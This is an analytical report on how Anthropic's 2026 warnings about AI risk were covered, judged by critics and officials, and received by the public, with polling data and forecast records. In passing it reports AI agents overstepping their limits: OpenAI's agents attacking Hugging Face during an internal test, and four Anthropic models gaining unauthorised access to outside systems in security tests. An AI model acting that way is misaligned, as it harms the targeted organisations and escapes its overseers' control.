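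In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. thezvi wanted him to say whether a pause would still be undesirable if every relevant country joined. Only the first reason would disappear in that case, so his answer would show how much of his opposition is about China.

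Some coverage of the open letter left out its conditions. The signatories asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that society would have "the option to buy time". But CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented this as a demand for a slowdown, and the article opened by stating that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Notebookcheck made the same mistake in its headline but corrected it in its first sentence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, kept the condition, writing that the tools were for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

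Headlines about Amodei's essays were often closer to what he wrote. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* was fair, since he wrote in September that "we must slow the pace". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also kept the main point of the June essay, though Amodei wanted the government to have that power only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November, however, Freedom Bunker wrote that Anthropic "halts" its next model, when the company had only postponed a training run.

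An error in the body of an article can matter more than one in the headline. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called the Hugging Face attack an "experiment". OpenAI was testing its agents at the time, but it had not planned for them to attack another company, which is why Amodei was worried.

### Executives who disagree

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September call, but Outlook India reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help against criminals who use released models, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

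Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang's better argument was that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, where others can check the work, as in medical research. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study show why outside checking matters. But openness wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down, and publishing the causes of a speed-up could help competitors go faster. Huang benefits from fast development, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies involved.

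In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that models anyone can download are safer because many people can examine them. He also thought that if such models were common, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. This second argument is strongest where more computing power gives defenders the advantage, as it may in cybersecurity. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a government can't patch people's bodies the way it patches software. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

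Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objected to Amodei's November plan because it depends on a trustworthy regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about making AI safe and none about the officials who could switch it off. The complaint is overstated if it covers all of Amodei's work, since his June essay has a section on limiting state power and asks for protection against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. But writing such protections into law is harder than asking for them, especially if officials have to act within a 60-day waiting period.

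Openly released models also make a slowdown harder, because companies can't recall them. Days before *Pacing the Frontier*, several of the same companies had supported a letter in favour of such models. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models, but warned that people could use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

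## How policy experts and officials judge the warnings

Policy writers, journalists, officials and safety campaigners have studied the same essays and reports and reached different conclusions about Anthropic's warnings. Some think the warnings are sincere and useful. Others see them as a plan to burden competitors, or as marketing. Still others think the company means what it says but acts against it. These views can overlap, since a company can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it. The company's motive also doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

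### Taking the warnings at face value

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein writes that Anthropic was "absolutely right to issue a warning" in its June report on AI building itself. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the article but takes no position of its own. Goldstein thinks Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. He notes that Anthropic never mentions China in its discussion of the problem, and he thinks a global pause is impossible without China.

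His case rests on internal figures that only Anthropic could supply, and he sometimes overstated them. He wrote that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than before, but the test measured how much Claude could speed up a small model's training code. He also expected self-improvement to cut the time between innovations to seconds, although training runs and experiments take far longer. His article is more useful on geopolitics than as an independent check on the measurements.

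In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the technology journalist Albergotti (2025) concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about whether AI will keep making simple mistakes that people have to catch, making progress gradual, or will learn to improve itself.

Better evidence of sincerity came in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reported that he put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He wrote this weeks before a share sale, when few marketing departments would have chosen such a message. But sincere people can be wrong, and Anthropic's staff aren't a random sample of experts,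 because people who fear AI are more likely to apply to a company founded on that fear.

### A strategy against competitors

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former White House AI adviser, has made the best-known case that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In May 2025, he said that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic had hyped them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". In October, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups.

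By August 2026, Sacks was attacking a proposal for an industry body to test models before release. He said Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win.

His argument about start-ups has some force because approval costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. If testing a model cost a hypothetical $20 million, that would have been 0.4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but many start-ups couldn't afford it.

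However, the charge doesn't fit SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, about three weeks before the governor signed it. The law applies mainly to the largest developers, so it covers Anthropic but almost no start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed New York's RAISE Act that December, while asking for a federal law.

Sacks has a stronger example in openly released models. In July 2026, he objected to calling Chinese models tainted by intellectual property theft, because American companies build on them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives two of his examples, the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Cursor competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so Anthropic would gain directly if customers or officials came to distrust such models, and rules well short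 of a ban could also help it.

Even if a developer were proven to want regulatory capture, the danger it warns about could still be real. Sacks has himself since warned that a company could train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein".

### Marketing

Anthropic published its June report three days after announcing that it had confidentially filed to sell shares (Anthropic, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* argued that the report also served as an advertisement for how quickly Claude could build Claude. It pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic hadn't separated the gains due to AI from those due to more computing power, better data or human researchers.

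Tom's Hardware also quotes two academic critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch", because it was presented as evidence of AI improving itself but showed people coding faster with AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down", though Anthropic had not asked for an immediate slowdown.

METR's November findings showed that the report had described something real. This weakened the marketing explanation but did not refute it, because an advertisement can be accurate, and a buyer who hears that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learns that it is good at programming. Marcus's distinction still holds, because people were directing the research.

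Critics of the company now face the same suspicion. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In the opinion article *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) says the resignation looked spontaneous, but a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. The firm's involvement is a reason to doubt how spontaneous the publicity was, but a poor reason to think the warning was an advertisement for Anthropic, since Coxon was attacking Anthropic's safety practices.

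### Sincere, but contradicted by conduct

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its fears. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that the staff are worried but accuses the company of "tractability washing". Shapira argues that by building AI itself, Anthropic makes the problem look manageable and the work look acceptable for everyone else. Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thought that Anthropic was well placed to handle safety but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence.

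Anthropic defends its work by arguing that less careful companies would set the pace if it left the field. Whether that justifies the work depends on how much Anthropic has improved its competitors' behaviour and how much it has sped them up, and nobody can measure either.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the defence harder to accept, because the company depends commercially on the process it wants the world to slow down. In thezvi's reading of the document, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

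### Why not slow down alone?

The day after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Sacks replied, "go ahead". His post, which Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes at length, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier and could slow it whenever they liked. He said demanding their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail. He also thought caution was good business, because customers want predictable models and the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

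When NPR put the question to Clark, he said, "We have multiple times in our history slowed down." Inskeep and Al-Waheidi reported that he didn't say what Anthropic had slowed, when, or for how long. He argued that one company's restraint would not relieve the pressure on an industry racing to build more capable systems, and called this a collective action problem.

A simple example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that company A is three months ahead of company B, both improve at the same speed, and A stops for six months. The best model in the world doesn't improve for three months, until B catches up. B then takes the lead, and progress resumes at the old pace. A's pause delays progress by three months, the length of its lead. If B had stopped instead, progress wouldn't have slowed.

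A leader can therefore gain some time by acting alone, though not the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. Clark's argument also doesn't cover accidents inside a company. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic could prevent such break-ins by suspending the tests, whatever its competitors did.

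The delayed training run that Amodei announced in November is a better example than Claude Mythos Preview, which Clark could have cited. The delay should postpone the next model for everyone, including Anthropic's researchers. Withholding a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release that spring, but its researchers were already using it by March.

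Sacks had written that if the companies didn't slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By that test, the delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, although six weeks is a small sacrifice.

His position also has problems. In August, he argued that rules slowing American companies would let China win, yet in September he encouraged a voluntary slowdown. If his August argument is right, a voluntary slowdown of the same length would help China just as much. He also conceded that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, which is a large part of the collective action problem.

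Product liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring anyone's approval. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has already chosen this route, with strict rules from 9 December. But a company can pay only what it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

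Clark's argument is strongest when competitors refuse to cooperate. But The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call. When companies say they agree, the remaining obstacles are mostly practical. They need a way to verify each other's restraint, and competition law may forbid them to coordinate. Governments can help with both problems, and that is a better reason to involve them than the claim that a company can do nothing alone.

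### What the warnings cost and who could check them

Outsiders can't observe an executive's motives, but they can see whether a warning was expensive and whether anyone could test it.

| Anthropic's warning in 2026 | Cost to the company | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is dangerously good at hacking (April) | Months of sales from its best model | Partly, through patched flaws and British government tests |
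| AI is speeding up AI research (June) | Little that is visible | Not in June; METR checked part of it by November |
| The industry must slow down (September) | A public attack by Trump | The pace, partly; the predicted harm, no |
| AI could threaten humanity (October prospectus) | Little, since leaving it out could have cost more | No |
| Frontier AI needs speed limits (November) | A training run delayed by at least six weeks | The delay, no |

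The warning about Mythos Preview does best on both tests, though not perfectly. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe vulnerabilities later drew scrutiny over how much it relied on a small manual sample. The broader warnings about loss of control do worse. In September, Clark himself told NPR, "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

Anthropic has also suffered for its politics, although it is hard to tell which setbacks came from its warnings. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in late February. That dispute was about Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, not its forecasts. In June, about a week after the report on AI building itself, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest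 models. Goldstein wrote that officials cited national security concerns without defining them.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, and that it expected to keep speaking out anyway. This statement is evidence of commitment, but it also protects the company from lawsuits if the backlash comes.

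None of this put investors off. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Overall, the warnings have probably done Anthropic little harm. A warning that harms the company giving it is good evidence of sincerity, but honest people also say things that do them no harm, so the lack of harm isn't evidence of deceit.

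### The record of earlier forecasts

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12. AI's share of the code at Google was 50% that autumn and 75% the following April, according to a blog post by the company's chief executive that Tom's Hardware cites. Even Anthropic measured only a little over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the end of the six-month period Amodei gave for reaching 90 percent.

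| Forecast | Made | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Wrong on the date, right on the direction |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2025 | Not met, though he had said "may" |
| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2025 | Too early to score; the window runs to 2030 |
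| Clark: "powerful AI" could be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027 | June 2025 | Not shown; the window is still open |
| Sacks: gradual improvement, not a runaway | October 2025 | Too low on pace for Anthropic; right that no runaway had occurred |
| Ryan Greenblatt, safety researcher: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Before METR's report | Probably too low; METR estimated 1.9 |

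Amodei's coding forecast looked badly wrong in September 2025 but much more accurate a year later. Someone who believed it but allowed an extra year would have been better prepared than someone who dismissed it. But a warning used to set policy needs roughly the right date, because a government that acts on a timeline several times too short may spend money on the wrong things or stop listening to warnings.

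The jobs forecast shows how a prediction can change as critics repeat it. Sacks criticised a claim that "50% of white collar jobs" would disappear within about two years. Amodei's forecast covered only entry-level jobs, over a period of up to five years.

Clark's forecast is harder to score because a system can be "possible to build" without anyone having built it. In March 2025, Anthropic described powerful AI as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and working on its own for days or weeks. Models have since solved some long-standing mathematical problems, but in October 2026 Claude was still mostly an assistant in Anthropic's research. Unless a much stronger model appears within a few months, Clark's date will have been too early.

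Greenblatt made the opposite mistake, and so did METR's own team, as thezvi points out. In this sample, company leaders expected AI too soon, while some careful outsiders underestimated its effect on research. The sample is too small, and too dependent on which forecasts people remember, to give a reliable correction factor for the next forecast.

### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

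Critics of Anthropic usually list the ways it profits from fear. The full list of interests is more mixed.

| Interest | Who has it | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China | Anthropic and other American developers | Alarm |
| Selling those chips | Nvidia | Calm |
| Distrust of openly released models | Companies that sell closed models | Alarm |
| Building products on open models | Start-ups, investors in them | Calm |
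| Demand for testing and safety research | Evaluators, safety charities | Alarm |
| Use of expensive data centres | Developers with fixed computing contracts | Calm |
| A high share price | Founders, employees, investors | Mostly calm, but also evidence of fast progress |

Anthropic's warnings about chip exports are the clearest example of warnings that suit the company making them. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and Wilcox argues that such language serves Anthropic's campaign against its rivals. Export controls may also be good policy, and Nvidia's opposition to them is at least as self-interested as Anthropic's support.

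Fast progress attracts investors to Anthropic's share sale, and the company's value rose from about $965 billion, the figure reported around its June filing, to $1.75 trillion in under six months. But investors would lose money if regulators took the warnings seriously enough to stop a release. Anthropic also needs to keep selling better models because it has promised to pay for computing power, some of it regardless of demand. Mills puts these commitments at $750 billion, while Head Topics' *Anthropic's Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant's Worst Enemy* gives more than $900 billion over 19 years.

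Staff now have a personal financial stake in decisions about safety delays. NPR reports that each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion and that employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. A safety delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost employees about $23 billion on paper.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints four of its seven directors, is supposed to resist such pressure, but the founders can dissolve it if they all agree and win a shareholder vote. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model.

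Since the listing, Anthropic has probably had a stronger financial interest in calm about its own models, while it still benefits from alarm about Chinese and open ones. Warnings deserve the most scepticism when they apply only to competitors.

On the day trading began, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make AI systems safe. He also told CNBC that AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles per hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic might choose 90 for now, which, taken literally, is still 1.5 times the old pace.

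### What governments did

The Trump administration has treated Anthropic's models as powerful while rejecting the company's policy advice. Officials restricted foreigners' access to two models in June, and Goldstein cites reports that the company had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The administration would have had little reason for either step if it believed the capability claims were pure hype. Yet Trump opposed the September call for a slowdown.

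On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The voluntary accord has no legal force. It adopts the companies' idea of outside checks but not the binding rules they requested.

Congress has held hearings but has not subpoenaed METR's unredacted report. Concern crosses party lines. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi reported that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon were appearing at the same event in September to urge faster action.

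On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she challenged Matt Clifford's new global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, and Onwurah called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest".

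The government was noncommittal at first. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), answered a letter from Liam Byrne, another committee chair, by saying he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Byrne's business committee then held hearings and published a report. Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company used different thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's proposals, which include a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims and pause dangerous training. The committee would keep the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute and leave ministers to decide how much risk society should accept.

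On 27 November, Byrne tried to fix the main weakness in the public evidence by asking Anthropic to provide METR's complete report by 4 December or justify each redaction. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) presents this as a demand from Parliament, but it was a letter from one committee's chair.

Within days, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, adopted much of the warning. He read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing that this was highly uncertain. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he announced a Cabinet committee on AI and had questioned Amodei and Hassabis about the pace of progress. He also wants to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group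 of large economies in 2027.

The institute tests models itself, so its judgement carries more weight than a minister's. But according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, its letter also cited AI companies' own warnings that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds. When an official letter and then a prime minister's speech repeat a company's statement, the public hears three warnings that rest partly on the same evidence.

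## What the public takes from the warnings

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the best-known company warnings of 2026. Polls measure that unease, but it is hard to tell from them whether Anthropic or anyone else caused it, because someone who has heard a chief executive's warning has probably also heard about job losses, faked videos and chatbots that make things up.

### How worried people are

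*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American polls that used random samples. It leaves out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

All five polls found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup (2026) let people choose a middle answer, and many did. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked people to choose between harm and good.

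| Pollster | Month and sample | Question | Negative | Positive | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March, 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or more good in daily life? | 55% | 34% | – |
| Gallup | May, 3,270 adults | Does AI do more harm, more good or equal amounts? | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center | June, 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 37% |

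Questions about extinction are even more sensitive to wording. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A person can reasonably be concerned about a danger that has a 1% chance, so these answers don't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026). The title, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, is unfair to voters who care about AI but rank two other issues higher. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. Most of the 6% must have listed AI for some other reason.

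Expected job losses are one likely reason. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

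### Before and after the summer of 2026

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Either event could have changed people's minds, but a yearly poll can't separate their effects.

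Other pollsters found a more recent rise. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's rose from 31% to 39% in a year, though this only returned it to about its 2023 level.

Quinnipiac finished its interviews before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so neither Mythos nor anything later can explain that rise. Pew interviewed people in late June, after the Mythos announcement and Anthropic's report on AI building itself, but before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It found concern two points higher than a year earlier, a difference that could easily be chance. If the spring warnings alarmed many people, Pew's question about daily life didn't detect it, although a question about catastrophic risk might have.

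There is less evidence from after the attack. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The poll took place within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown and two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Even if concern rose, the poll's timing makes it impossible to tell whether people were reacting to the warning or to the attack it was about.

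Comparing different pollsters can also create a false trend. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 64%, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The difference is more likely to come from how the pollsters recruit people than from Americans growing calmer over a summer of AI break-ins. YouGov, unlike NORC, uses an opt-in panel.

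In the September poll that CBS News reported, people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also wanted America to develop it faster than China. That is close to Amodei's position. His essay may have strengthened this opinion but can't have created it, because many voters held a similar view nine months earlier. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

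### Whom people trust

Companies that warn about AI are speaking to people who don't trust companies much. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup results reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 5% thought that the organisations leading AI development represented their interests, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, and 76% thought businesses weren't open enough about how they use AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*.

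These questions don't measure whether people believe a company's warnings, because someone who distrusts Anthropic's promises may still believe the company when it admits that its product is dangerous.

Americans want their government to act but doubt that it can. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. Amodei wants Congress to oversee AI, but when Fox asked voters in December who should do it, 24% chose Congress, compared with 28% for the technology industry and 26% for state governments.

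People in other countries trust their governments to regulate AI more than Americans do. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and Stanford HAI reports the results in the 2026 AI Index. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with 81% in Singapore, 39% in Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of all. But when Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said yes. The results of these two similar questions differ by 13 points, so small differences between countries may not mean much.

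Across the Ipsos countries, 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said the products made them nervous, which means many people must have said both. People in Southeast Asia were generally the most optimistic. Part of that optimism may come from the method, because online surveys can overrepresent younger, urban and educated people in emerging economies. Stanford HAI gives this caution about a different global survey, but it probably applies here too. The Ipsos survey also came more than a year before the summer of 2026, so it can't show how people outside America reacted to that year's warnings.

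### Why fast progress is hard to see

Transformer observed in December 2025 that the year's largest gains were in coding agents, and argued that most users couldn't tell how much AI had improved. OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because existing ones were already good enough for questions such as which film to watch.

The formula behind Epoch's index shows how this can happen. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. For illustration, we can assign invented difficulties of 110 to an everyday question and 160 to a hard programming job, both with a slope of 0.1.

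| Task | GPT-5 succeeds | GPT-6 Astra succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Hard programming job | 27% | 67% |

Someone who asks ten everyday questions a week would go from about nine bad answers a year to two, and might not notice. A programmer would see a tool go from usually failing to usually working.

Surveys support the first part of the argument, that most people don't use AI for the work where it has improved most. The Decoder reported that in March 2026, 51% of Americans had used AI for research, 28% for writing and 27% for data analysis, while 27% had never used it. Only 18% of blue-collar workers used it in their jobs. In February, YouGov (2026) found that only 23% used AI regularly. But the share who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

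It is less clear whether people underestimate progress as a result. Quinnipiac found in March that 51% thought AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which seems to contradict Transformer. But that answer depends on what they had expected, and saying that AI is moving "too fast" is a judgement about what is desirable. People can give either answer with little idea of how much the models have improved.

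The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to predict specific AI milestones, and Stanford HAI summarises the answers. On questions about capabilities, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The public's forecast of AI's accuracy on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030 was 25 percentage points below the experts', so it was at most 75%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

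This supports Transformer's claim, except that the public rated AI's chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics higher than the experts did. People may underestimate steady improvement but overestimate the chance of a spectacular breakthrough, the kind of progress films and headlines usually feature.

People can underestimate AI progress and still worry about AI. AI experts generally expect faster progress than the public does, but they are also more optimistic. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Companies that publish steeper charts to raise concern may be explaining a pace of progress that most worried people weren't basing their worry on.

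Using AI doesn't have a simple effect on people's views of it either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 34% of heavy AI users were negative about AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But 53% of adults under 30 were negative, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, even though younger adults use AI more. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that young adults' concern was rising.

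### What experiments on messages have found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common complaint about warnings of catastrophe, that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The researchers decided at random who saw which message, so the experiment can show cause and effect.

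In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes, one of the researchers, called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. She was evidently not trying to defend the people who warn about them, which makes the result a little more credible.

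The experiments answer the complaint only for individual readers. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing on extinction has no time left for biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both. Critics concerned about legislators' time or research money could therefore accept the study's findings and still object. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, so hearing warnings for years could have a different effect.

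Campaigners want to know whether a message makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. Some of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out what works. However, the sample is rather small. Even if they had split it into only two groups, they could have reliably detected only differences of about nine percentage points or more.

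Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. Anthropic's June report gave time horizons of an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours a year later. A reader who expects the same gain over the next year would predict 22.5 hours for March 2027, but if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will be 96 hours. Showing people METR's chart might correct this mistake, but many could also take it to mean that AI can work alone for 96 hours.

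None of these polls or experiments isolates the effect of a company's warning. To measure it, researchers could give the same text to three random groups, attributing it to Anthropic in one, a university scientist in another and a government institute in the third, while a fourth group reads nothing about AI. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A separate group could see the time-horizon chart and then predict what AI will be able to do in a year, which would show whether the chart changes people's expectations as well as their fears.
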